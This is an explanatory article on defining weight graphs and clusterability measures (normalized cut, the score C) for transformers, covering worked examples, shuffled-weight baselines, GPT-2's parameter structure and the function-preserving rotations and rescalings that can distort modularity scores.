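# Defining weight graphs for transformers with residual streams and attention

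## Weight graphs, clusterability and the parts of a transformer

A weight graph represents a neural network as a graph whose nodes are the network's units and whose edge strengths are set by the trained parameters. Researchers use these graphs to look for clusters, which are groups of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A network is clusterable if it divides cleanly into clusters. Training can encourage this with a clusterability penalty, a loss term that favors weight within clusters over weight between them.

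The method was developed on image classifiers, where the choice of graph is nearly automatic because most layers follow one another in a chain. Language models are transformers, which have a different architecture, so researchers must decide what counts as a node or an edge before clustering. Different decisions give different graphs, and possibly different conclusions about the same model.

Researchers define weight graphs for transformers in the hope of handling a large model in pieces. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set out to split models into modules and interpret each one in isolation, which works only if the modules barely interact. A weight graph could also help with removing specific abilities. *LLM Modularity*, a forum post, describes an attempt to prune a language model so that it lost the ability to write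 code but kept every other ability, and then an attempt to do the reverse. If the parts of the model used for coding formed their own cluster, the graph would show which parts to prune.

The graph might also mislead, since it records only the weights, not what the units compute. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer and found that the weight graph became more modular, but the sets of units behind individual decisions were no smaller and overlapped no less. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, turn a network into a graph and cluster it. They test how clusterable the graph is and then, separately, whether the clusters have specialized functions.

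### Normalized cut, with a four-node example

In a weighted graph every edge carries a non-negative number, its edge weight. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights on its edges, and the volume of a set of nodes is the sum of their degrees. To score a division of the nodes into k clusters, take each cluster in turn, add up the weight of the edges that leave it, and divide by the cluster's volume. The sum of these k fractions is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

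n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ (weight of edges leaving Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

It runs from 0, when no edge crosses a boundary, to k, when every edge does. Lower is more clusterable.

A tiny example network has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. Its edge weights are 4 for a–c, 1 for a–d, 2 for b–c and 3 for b–d, so the degrees are 5 for a, 5 for b, 6 for c and 4 for d. If a is grouped with c, and b with d, the clusters have volumes 11 and 9, and the two edges between them have a total weight of 1 + 2 = 3. The n-cut is then 3/11 + 3/9, or about 0.61. Pairing a with d and b with c gives 7/9 + 7/11, or about 1.41. Splitting by layer, with the inputs in one cluster and the outputs in the other, gives 2, the worst possible score, because every edge runs between the layers.

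Dividing by volume guards against the trivial answer of slicing off one weakly attached node and calling the rest a cluster. In the example, isolating d gives a score of 4/4 + 4/16 = 1.25, twice the score of the good division.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. If we pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. This is about 0.30 for the four-node network.

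### The graph for feed-forward and convolutional networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest feed-forward network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. They draw an edge between each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and between no others. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. They leave out biases, because each bias belongs to a single neuron. They also leave out neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning, the deletion of small weights.

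The resulting graph is undirected, and its edges have no signs. Because it uses absolute values, the analysis cannot distinguish positive associations between neurons from negative ones, as Hod, Filan and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so an exact search is impractical on large graphs. Filan and colleagues instead use spectral clustering, which solves a relaxed version of the problem. They compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and take the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one coordinate, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups the neurons into clusters. The main experiments use k = 12.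 Repeating some of them with 4, 7 and 10 clusters gave similar results, but with 2 clusters no network was unusually clusterable.

The procedure can still produce a misleading n-cut. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest, so the value was uninformative about most of the network. The researchers retrained those networks until the problem went away.

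Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images when this work began, slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a full output map, called a channel, and Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a node. A small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the edge weight is the L1 norm of that grid, the sum of its absolute values. Using the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, gave essentially the same findings. This version of the graph excludes the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

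Many of these networks also put batch normalization between convolutions. It standardizes each channel and then multiplies it by a learned factor γ. After training, the standard deviation σ is a stored constant, so the operation is a fixed rescaling. Hod and colleagues include it in the graph by multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant.

### Shuffled weights as a baseline

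A low n-cut alone proves little, because a network with a few large weights and most others close to zero tends to split into clusters wherever the large weights happen to be. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, rebuild and recluster the graph, and record the n-cut, repeating this 50 times. Shuffling keeps each layer's weight values but randomizes their arrangement. For convolutional networks, they instead shuffle the edges between channels after building the graph. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled versions.

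The four-node network fails this test. Its four weights can fill the four positions in 24 ways. Eight of those arrangements have the original's best n-cut of 0.61, eight have 0.83 and eight have 1.01. One random shuffle in three does as well as the original, so 0.61 is no evidence of structure.

The results for larger networks are more mixed. The MLPs and the small convolutional network in the table were trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and their figures are averages over five training runs. The last three networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

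| Network | n-cut | Shuffles (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, no regularization | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 |
| MLP, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 |
| MLP, L1 regularization | 9.06 | 6.50 ± 0.14 |
| Small convolutional network | 10.69 | 10.67 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 ± 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 |

L1 regularization, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06. But the same weights in random positions have an n-cut of 6.50, so the trained arrangement is much less clusterable than a random one.

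Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut in the table, and its shuffles score almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the network's modular architecture. Transformers should show a similar pattern, because their attention layers consist of separate heads before training begins.

Weights can also be shuffled in more than one way. Training helps determine which weights in a pruned network are zero, and a full shuffle destroys that pattern. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, leaving the zeros in place, and their pruned MLPs were still more clusterable than these shuffles. Zhang reports both comparisons for the MLP blocks of the vision transformer. The unpruned network's n-cut was 0.27 lower than that of its shuffles. After 70% pruning, the gap was 0.54 against full shuffles but 0.33 against shuffles that kept the zeros in place, so most of the increase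 came from the choice of which weights to delete.

Networks trained with a clusterability penalty should also be compared with their own shuffles. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian to the loss, because low eigenvalues indicate that a graph is easy to divide. On small MLPs, this penalty reduced the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without lowering test accuracy. However, the shuffles of the penalized networks averaged 8.14, and only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Much of the reduction apparently came from the penalty making the weights more uneven. The result was more convincing when pruning was added. The n-cut was 5.51, compared with 6.31 for the shuffles, and seven networks in ten had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Test accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 93.4% for pruned networks without the penalty.

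### The score C

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler measure that gradient descent can optimize directly. Take one weight matrix W and assign every input and every output to one of k clusters. Then

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

C is 1 for a perfect split and about 1/k for k equal clusters with no structure. In the four-node example, with a and c in one cluster and b and d in the other, C is (16 + 9)/(16 + 1 + 4 + 9) = 25/30, or 0.83, compared with a chance level of 0.5. Using absolute values instead of squares would give 0.7. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so a penalty based on C penalizes the strongest connections between clusters most.

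Computing C takes one pass over the entries of the matrix, and training can skip the clustering step. Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters in advance as contiguous blocks of equal size, then train with a penalty that moves the weights into them. Fixing the sizes matters because C has no volumes in its denominator, so a single cluster holding every unit would score a perfect 1.

Ordinary training does not produce high values of C. When spectral clustering split a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups, C was only about 0.6. Training with the penalty produces a much higher C.

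### A transformer as a set of reads and writes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but it has all the parts that cause difficulty here and its weights are public. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page lists 12 layers, a width of 768, 12 attention heads per layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum of 1,024 positions. The model is a decoder-only transformer, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

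*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits graph-building. Its central object is the residual stream, which has one vector for each token position, with 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small. Each vector starts as the token embedding plus, in GPT-2, a second vector that encodes the position. The stream then passes through 12 layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both kinds read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, do their computation, and write by multiplying the result by another matrix and adding it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embeddings and everything that earlier layers have written. At the end, the unembedding matrix reads the stream and turns it into one score per vocabulary token.

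Attention moves information between positions. Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions. It computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from the stream vector x at each position. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another scores how relevant the second position is to the first, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, then multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream. Software usually stacks the results of all the heads and applies one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as letting each head add its own output, so a single head can be treated as a unit of analysis.

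The MLP layer works on one position at a time and has the same form as the feed-forward networks above, with a single hidden layer. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on building GPT-2, gives the hidden layer's width as 3,072, the usual four times the width of the residual stream.

| Matrix | Role | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | writes | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Positional embedding | writes | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
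| Query, key and value, per head | read | 768 × 64 each | 147,456 |
| Attention output, per head | writes | 64 × 768 | 49,152 |
| MLP input, per layer | reads | 768 × 3,072 | 2,359,296 |
| MLP output, per layer | writes | 3,072 × 768 | 2,359,296 |
| Unembedding | reads | 768 × 50,257 | same weights as the token embedding |

Each layer's twelve heads and one MLP have 7,077,888 weights, excluding biases and normalization parameters, so twelve layers have 84,934,656. A clusterability penalty would act mostly on these weights.

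### Where the simple graph breaks down

Filan's rule joins neurons in adjacent layers. In a transformer, every layer is in effect adjacent to every later one, because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 coordinates and the model has 36,864 MLP neurons, or 48 per coordinate, so a graph that uses the coordinates as nodes routes all connections between neurons through relatively few nodes. Hod and colleagues faced a mild form of the problem in ResNets, image classifiers with connections that skip layers. They treated a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons, which keeps the graph simple but removes the link between layers that read the same signal. The coordinates are also a doubtful choice of node, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the model's behaviour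 unchanged.

In an MLP, the edge weight between two units is a fixed number that describes how much of one unit's output reaches the other. In an attention head, the query and key both depend on the residual stream, and their product determines how much of a value vector passes from one position to another. The strength of that connection changes with every text, so no single parameter records it.

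Normalization is also a problem. GPT-2 applies layer normalization before every attention and MLP layer and again before the unembedding. Unlike batch normalization in a trained network, layer normalization divides by a standard deviation computed from the current stream vector. Its learned multipliers can be folded into the neighbouring weights, as γ was, but the division cannot be, and it makes each coordinate affect the scale of all the others.

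The embedding matrices connect every token in the vocabulary to every residual coordinate. If tokens were nodes, as pixels are in Filan's MLP graph, they would outnumber all the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. The model also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each weight in that matrix would represent two edges, one at the start of the computation and one at the end.

An early forum post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (September 2022), considered the graph approach for OPT, a family of transformers from Meta built much like GPT, and concluded that "this doesn't really work" because of attention. The post argued that there is no good way to decide how large the graph should be, because the computation grows with the number of tokens, and with only one token the attention block reduces to an identity transform. The last claim is imprecise. With one token,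 the softmax gives that token an attention weight of 1, and the head applies the fixed linear map W_O W_V, which need not be the identity. But a one-token graph does leave out how the model chooses where to attend.

A graph built from parameters has a definite size, since the model reuses the same weights at every position, and people have since built such graphs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the nodes are neurons, attention channels and individual reads and writes of residual coordinates, and every nonzero weight is an edge. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of a part that writes to the stream and a later part that reads from it, including the embeddings and unembedding. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and computing the map takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Part of the objection still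 stands, because these graphs show which connections the weights permit but not how much any given text uses them.

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the 2022 post, raised a doubt that applies to MLPs as well. Graph measures assume that connections add up, so two positive weights into the same neuron count as twice the connection. But the two source neurons may carry nearly the same signal with opposite signs, in which case their contributions largely cancel. Suppose one neuron's output is always 1 minus the other's, and both feed a third neuron with weight 2. Together they send the third neuron 2 whatever the input, so they give it no information about the input. Yet the weight graph shows two strong edges, and clustering will tend to put all three neurons in one cluster. Comparing the network with shuffled versions of its weights doesn't solve this, because that comparison also leaves out what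 the neurons compute. Bushnaq suggested rewriting each layer in a basis where its features are orthogonal before measuring anything. Finding such a basis requires the model's activations as well as its weights.

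## Changes to the weights that leave the model's behaviour the same

Rewriting a layer in a different basis, as Bushnaq suggested, changes the stored weights without changing what the model does. Many other edits do the same, and they provide a first check on any weight graph, because two sets of weights that compute the same function should get the same modularity score. If they don't, the score reflects how the weights are written down.

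Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove a general version for claims about a network's internal representations. If a function-preserving change to the weights turns a true claim into a false one, the claim is not about the function the model computes. They agree with the objection that the geometry of the particular weights training returns is a fact about the model people actually have, but reply that this fact belongs to the weights together with the training run that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalize from it has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs.

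The check matters even more for a clusterability penalty than for a measurement, because gradient descent can lower the penalty by rewriting the same function in a better-scoring form, which is often easier than separating the function's parts.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Filan and colleagues identified this problem in their penalty. Their networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, its output becomes c times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then keeps the network's function the same. However, some of the network's weights are now closer to zero, so a clustering algorithm can cut those edges while removing little total weight from the graph.

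A small network shows how much this can matter. It has inputs a and b, hidden neurons g and h, outputs y and z, and no biases. Six connections have weight 1: a–g, a–h, b–h, g–y, g–z and h–z. The other two, b–g and h–y, have weight 0. One cluster contains a, g and y, and the other contains b, h and z, so a–h and g–z are the only nonzero connections between clusters. The table shows the effect of rescaling g. In every row, the score C is the same for the input and output matrices.

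| Version of the same network | C | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| g's inputs × 3, outputs ÷ 3 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| g's inputs × 100, outputs ÷ 100 | 0.9999 | 0.21 |
| Any of these after Filan's renormalization | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Scaling up g's inputs makes the clean connection a–g dominate the first matrix, and scaling down its outputs makes the unwanted connection g–z negligible in the second. We can bring C as close to 1 as we like by raising c.

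Filan and colleagues prevent this by renormalizing the network after every gradient step. For each hidden neuron, they compute x, the square root of the summed squares of its incoming weights and bias. They then multiply the incoming weights and bias by √2/x and the outgoing weights by x/√2, so that the incoming weights and bias of every hidden neuron have a norm of √2. They chose this value to keep the benefits of He initialization, a standard way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks. In the example, all three versions become the same network, with C at 0.75.

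GPT-2's MLPs do not have this freedom because they use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplying the input of GELU by c does not multiply its output by c. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats GELU layers as allowing only reordering of their units. But many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated MLPs, which have two input matrices. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the output of the first matrix, multiplies the result unit by unit with the output of the second, then applies the output matrix. No nonlinear function is applied to the second matrix's output, so we can multiply a unit's weights in that matrix by any nonzero number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the layer's output, as Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*.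 A penalty on a gated MLP therefore needs a renormalization step like Filan's.

Normalization layers, including those in GPT-2, allow another rescaling. If we double one coordinate's gain and offset and halve the weights that read that coordinate from the normalized stream, nothing downstream changes. But the score of a graph built from the raw read matrices does change, so the edge weights must include the gains.

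Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training, offers some protection. In the example, that sum is 6 for the original network and about 10,000 for the version with c = 100. But weight decay is usually mild, and a strong clusterability penalty could outweigh it. It also does nothing to discourage rotations, because rotating a weight matrix doesn't change its sum of squares, as Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant*.

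### The changes a transformer allows

A transformer has more function-preserving changes. In the table, a read matrix W turns the stream vector x into Wx, and a write matrix W adds Wu to the stream, where u is the output of a head or of the MLP's hidden units. P is a permutation matrix, R is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and M and N are any invertible 64 × 64 matrices. M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. Biases change along with the weights.

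| Change | Formula | Freedom in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units of an MLP | W_in → P W_in, W_out → W_out Pᵀ | 3,072! orders per layer |
| Reorder the heads of a layer | swap whole heads | 12! orders per layer |
| Rotate the residual stream | read: W → W Rᵀ; write: W → R W | up to 294,528 angles, shared by the whole model |
| Change the query-key basis | W_Q → M W_Q, W_K → M⁻ᵀ W_K | 4,096 numbers per head |
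| Change the value-output basis | W_V → N W_V, W_O → W_O N⁻¹ | 4,096 numbers per head |

Reordering units only renames nodes, so it doesn't matter for most graphs. It does change C when the clusters are fixed blocks, as in the training method of Golechha and colleagues, because listing the same MLP units in a different order puts them in different blocks. Anyone using C to measure a finished model therefore has to search for the best assignment of units to clusters first.

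Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's behaviour, because every new read matrix undoes the rotation. If the stream holds Rx instead of x, the new read matrix W Rᵀ gives W Rᵀ R x = Wx, since Rᵀ R is the identity. Heads and neurons then receive what they received before, and the new write matrices add their results to the stream in rotated form. All layers must use the same R, because they all add to the same vector.

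The normalization layers must also commute with the rotation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so it does not affect the division. Multiplying by the gains generally does not commute with a rotation, because each gain applies to a particular coordinate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore absorbs the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Theus and colleagues show how to absorb that step too, which turns the layer into an RMSNorm.

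Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested these conditions on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters, measuring the largest change in its predicted next-token probabilities. Rotating all the matrices together caused essentially no change, but giving each matrix its own random rotation caused a significant change.

A rotation can greatly change individual coordinates. Before rotation, the input to the MLP in the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B has a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the model, which removed these outliers without changing the function the model computes. In a graph with residual coordinates as nodes, such coordinates could easily be hubs in one version and ordinary nodes in the other.

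Inside a head, the query and key matrices affect the model only through their product. The attention score between positions with stream vectors x and x′ is

(W_Q x)ᵀ (W_K x′) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x′

and inserting Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ, which is the identity, between W_Qᵀ and W_K leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the value and output matrices, since W_O N⁻¹ N W_V = W_O W_V. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so these two changes alone allow 1,179,648 numbers to vary freely. They include pure rescalings, such as tripling one query dimension and dividing the matching key dimension by three.

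The 64 internal dimensions of a head are therefore poor candidates for nodes. The same problem affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some stored keys based on the angles between them. Yao and colleagues point out that two equivalent sets of weights can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens, because M changes the angles between keys without changing any attention score.

Many newer models have less query-key freedom because they use rotary position encoding. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream, whereas rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. A matrix M placed before these rotations cancels out only if it commutes with all of them. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk,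 Shulga and colleagues, 2026) shows that building M from separate 2 × 2 rotations aligned with the pairs is sufficient. Each pair can also be scaled up in the query and down by the same factor in the key. A 64-dimensional head has 32 pairs with one angle and one scale each, so 64 free numbers remain instead of 4,096.

Rotary encoding solves only part of the problem for a weight graph. It prevents mixing between different pairs of coordinates, but each pair can still be rescaled. This rescaling can lower a penalty on the query and key matrices without changing the model's behaviour, as it can for a ReLU neuron. Rotary encoding also does not affect the values, so N can still be any invertible matrix. In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so all the heads in a group must use the same M and N.

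Even the number of nodes can vary. Theus and colleagues note that we can replace one head with two copies that attend to the same places, giving one copy a share α of the output and the other the remaining 1 − α. The wider model computes the same function, but its graph has an extra head. Comparisons of n-cuts between models of different widths have to allow for this.

### A split that a 45-degree rotation hides

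Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and two neurons read from it. The first neuron reads the first coordinate and the second neuron reads the second, so the read matrix is the identity. If each neuron shares a cluster with the coordinate it reads, C is 1 and the n-cut is 0.

Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees and change every matrix that reads or writes it accordingly. The new read matrix is

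W Rᵀ = (1/√2) × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

All four entries have an absolute value of about 0.71, and each square is 0.5. C is therefore (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, the chance level for two clusters, and the n-cut is 1. Both neurons still receive the same inputs, and the model's outputs are unchanged. Shuffling the weights does not help, because every arrangement of four entries of equal size has the same score.

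For a rotation by an angle θ, C is cos²θ. It drops to 0 at 90 degrees only because the coordinates have swapped places, so reassigning them to the opposite clusters brings it back to 1. At 45 degrees, C is 1/2 and no reassignment raises it.

The effect is just as strong in a large model. A random rotation of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates would spread each neuron's squared input weights almost evenly across them. With k equal clusters, the expected C of every MLP input matrix would then be 1/k, however well separated the original matrix was. A model with a low C in the stored basis may therefore still have a split.

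### What explicit gains rule out

The normalization gains give a reason to prefer the stored basis. Sweeney asks which rotations remain possible if the normalization layers keep their gains as separate parameters, one per coordinate. A rotation R turns the diagonal matrix of gains, diag(γ), into R diag(γ) Rᵀ, which must also be diagonal to represent a list of gains. If all the gains differ, this happens only when R sends each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis, possibly reversed.

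This leads to a theorem about the native coordinates, the ones in which the model is stored. In a model with RMSNorm and sufficiently varied gains, the only rotations allowed are reorderings and sign flips of these coordinates. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and flipping the signs of only some coordinates changes the mean in a way that no reordering can repair. Flipping every sign only negates the mean, so LayerNorm models allow reorderings and one global sign flip, but no other rotations.

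In numerical tests, reordering the coordinates and randomly flipping their signs changed the output scores of RMSNorm models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. When Sweeney flipped the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the scores changed by as much as 105.8.

Two coordinates could still rotate into each other if their gains matched in every normalization layer of the model. Sweeney checked the stored gains in five public models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, and one version of TinyLlama-1.1B. Ties within a single layer were common. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had exactly the same gain. But no pair matched in all 33 of that model's normalization layers, and the other four models had no such pairs either.

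If a graph uses residual coordinates as nodes and its edge weights are based on absolute values or squares, the changes that the theorem allows do not affect its n-cut, or its C under the best assignment of coordinates to clusters. Flipping signs leaves the edge weights the same, and reordering the coordinates only renames the nodes.

But the theorem does not cover every pair of equivalent models. We can fold the gains of an RMSNorm model into its weight matrices and set all the stored gains to 1. The result is a valid set of weights for the same architecture, and because the gains are now equal, any rotation leaves the model's behaviour the same. Sweeney acknowledges that the theorem describes only changes that keep the gains explicit. The theorem shows that the stored axes are special in the parameters, but not that they are the right axes for finding clusters.

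Sweeney's comparisons between models are also relevant to the requirement of stability across training runs. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B matched coordinate for coordinate, as did those of two other models. But between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, only 15 of 1,536 coordinates had the same match on all four sets of text. A list of the coordinates in a cluster may therefore carry over to a fine-tuned version of the same model, but it will mean little for a model trained from scratch.

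### When a better score is real

Rotations and rescalings can both raise C without changing the function the model computes. They should be treated differently, because a rotation can reveal a separation that already exists in the model, while a rescaling only inflates C.

Suppose that after some rotation, every matrix that reads or writes the stream is block-diagonal, meaning that all weights between different clusters are zero. The stream then consists of several perpendicular subspaces, and each head and each neuron reads from and writes to only one of them. This was also true before the rotation, which only made the separation visible as zeros, because the description does not depend on the coordinates. The clusters affect each other through the stream only via the normalization layers, which divide all the coordinates by a common number.

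Rescaling doesn't set any weight to zero. In the ReLU example with c = 3, the weight of g–z falls to a third, but g's output is three times as large, so z receives the same signal as before. Deleting the two connections between the clusters changes the outputs by exactly the same amount in the original and rescaled networks. Rescaling therefore makes the clusters no easier to separate, even though it raises C from 0.67 to 0.91.

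The argument for rotations is strongest when the blocks are exact, because a search over 294,528 angles will find some improvement for almost any weights, including random ones. For a single matrix, the search can even succeed completely. The singular value decomposition writes any query matrix as W_Q = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. If we rotate the stream by Vᵀ and the head's internal dimensions by Uᵀ, the query matrix becomes S, which has a C of 1 whatever the weights were. A high score is informative only because the same rotation of the stream has to work for all the matrices at once, and GPT-2 small has 600 of them, counting each head's separately and leaving out the embeddings. The fair baseline is the best score that the same search finds for shuffled weights.

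Any invertible matrix inside a head is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) followed by a stretch along perpendicular directions. The rotation can reveal structure within the head, but the stretch is a rescaling and should not count as an improvement.

### Three remedies

One way to pass the check is to compute edge weights only from quantities that the equivalent models share. For a ReLU neuron, one such quantity is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. The path from a through g to y has strength 1 × 1 in the original network and 3 × 1/3 in the rescaled one. For a head, the natural choices are the query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and the output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that the attention output identifies the value and output matrices only through their product.

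*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains that the output-value matrix of a head can have a rank no higher than the head's width, so adjusting the product directly during training, without this limit, amounts to training a different kind of model. A clusterability penalty can avoid this by calculating the product from the stored matrices and passing the gradient back to them. A graph built from the products is coarser, because the neuron or the head's internal dimensions no longer appear as nodes. The individual entries of W_QK and W_OV also still depend on the basis of the residual stream, and rotating it leaves only summaries such as the square root of their summed squares unchanged.

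A second approach, such as Filan's renormalization, converts every model to a fixed normal form before scoring it. This takes little compute and keeps all the nodes, but the score depends on the normal form chosen. In the ReLU example, fixing the root of the summed squares of each neuron's inputs gives a C of 0.75, while fixing the sum of their absolute values gives 0.83. Equivalent networks get equal scores under either rule, so both rules pass the check, but scores from different rules are not comparable. A normal form for the residual stream would be a rule for choosing its basis, and the right choice of rule is less obvious there.

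The third remedy is to define a model's score as the best score among its equivalent versions. Bento and Seabra do this for quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Quantization works badly when a few values are much larger than the rest, so they look for rotations that even the values out. In each head they rotate the space between the value and output matrices. They also rotate the MLP's hidden values, but this requires an extra multiplication when the model runs, because rotating before the nonlinear function gives a different result from rotating after it.

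The rotations are learned during training, with an extra loss term that approximates the largest absolute value after rotation. R is computed as (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is a trained matrix with Aᵀ = −A, so it remains a rotation throughout. The gradient of the extra term updates only A, while the model's own weights learn from the usual language-modelling loss. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 9.56 with or without the rotations. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) After the weights were reduced to 4 bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them. The test used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, but it shows that gradient descent can search through equivalent weights while the model is training.

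For clusterability, 1 − C could replace the outlier term. The gradient should again update only the rotation when measuring how separable a finished model is, but should also update the weights when training a model to be separable. Either way, the search has to exclude rescalings, because the ReLU network's best score over all equivalent versions approaches 1 even though its clusters are connected. A practical penalty will probably have to combine a normal form for the scales of neurons, products for the insides of heads, and a search over rotations for the residual stream. The search may miss the best rotation, in which case the model is more separable than its score suggests.

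## One graph for each weight matrix or MLP block

The simplest weight graph for a transformer leaves the layers unconnected. Each weight matrix gets its own graph, with the matrix's inputs on one side, its outputs on the other, and an edge for every weight. Golechha and colleagues trained language models with a clusterability penalty on such graphs. This construction avoids many difficulties of the transformer architecture because no edge passes through an attention pattern or a normalization layer. But separate graphs cannot show whether a cluster in one matrix continues in the next.

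If we divide the graph of an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small into four equal clusters, each contains 192 residual coordinates and 768 neurons.

A slightly larger graph covers a whole MLP block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the block's standard form as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream vector and σ is the nonlinear function. The two matrices share the hidden neurons, so we can join their graphs there, as Zhang did for the pruned vision transformer. For GPT-2 small, the joined graph has 4,608 nodes, with each residual coordinate appearing twice, once as an input and once as an output. Joining the graphs puts each neuron in a single cluster, whereas clustering them separately could put it in two. The two copies of a coordinate can still fall in different clusters, so a cluster may read from one group of coordinates and write to another.

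The graph definition needs small changes for some newer models. In gated MLPs, such as those of Llama 3, the graph has to combine the weights of the two input matrices, for instance by adding their squares. In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, each expert is an MLP with its own matrices, so each can have its own graph.

### Clustering a finished matrix

Golechha and colleagues adapted Filan's spectral method to two-sided graphs to find out whether ordinary training already produces clusters. They start with a matrix A of similarities between each input and each output, and divide every entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums. They then compute the k leading left and right singular vectors and use k-means to group the inputs and outputs separately.

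The similarities can come from the absolute values of the weights, since the square roots require non-negative sums. They can also come from training gradients, on the theory that weights that change together belong to the same circuit. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version found somewhat better clusters, but its scores were not far above the chance level of 1/k.

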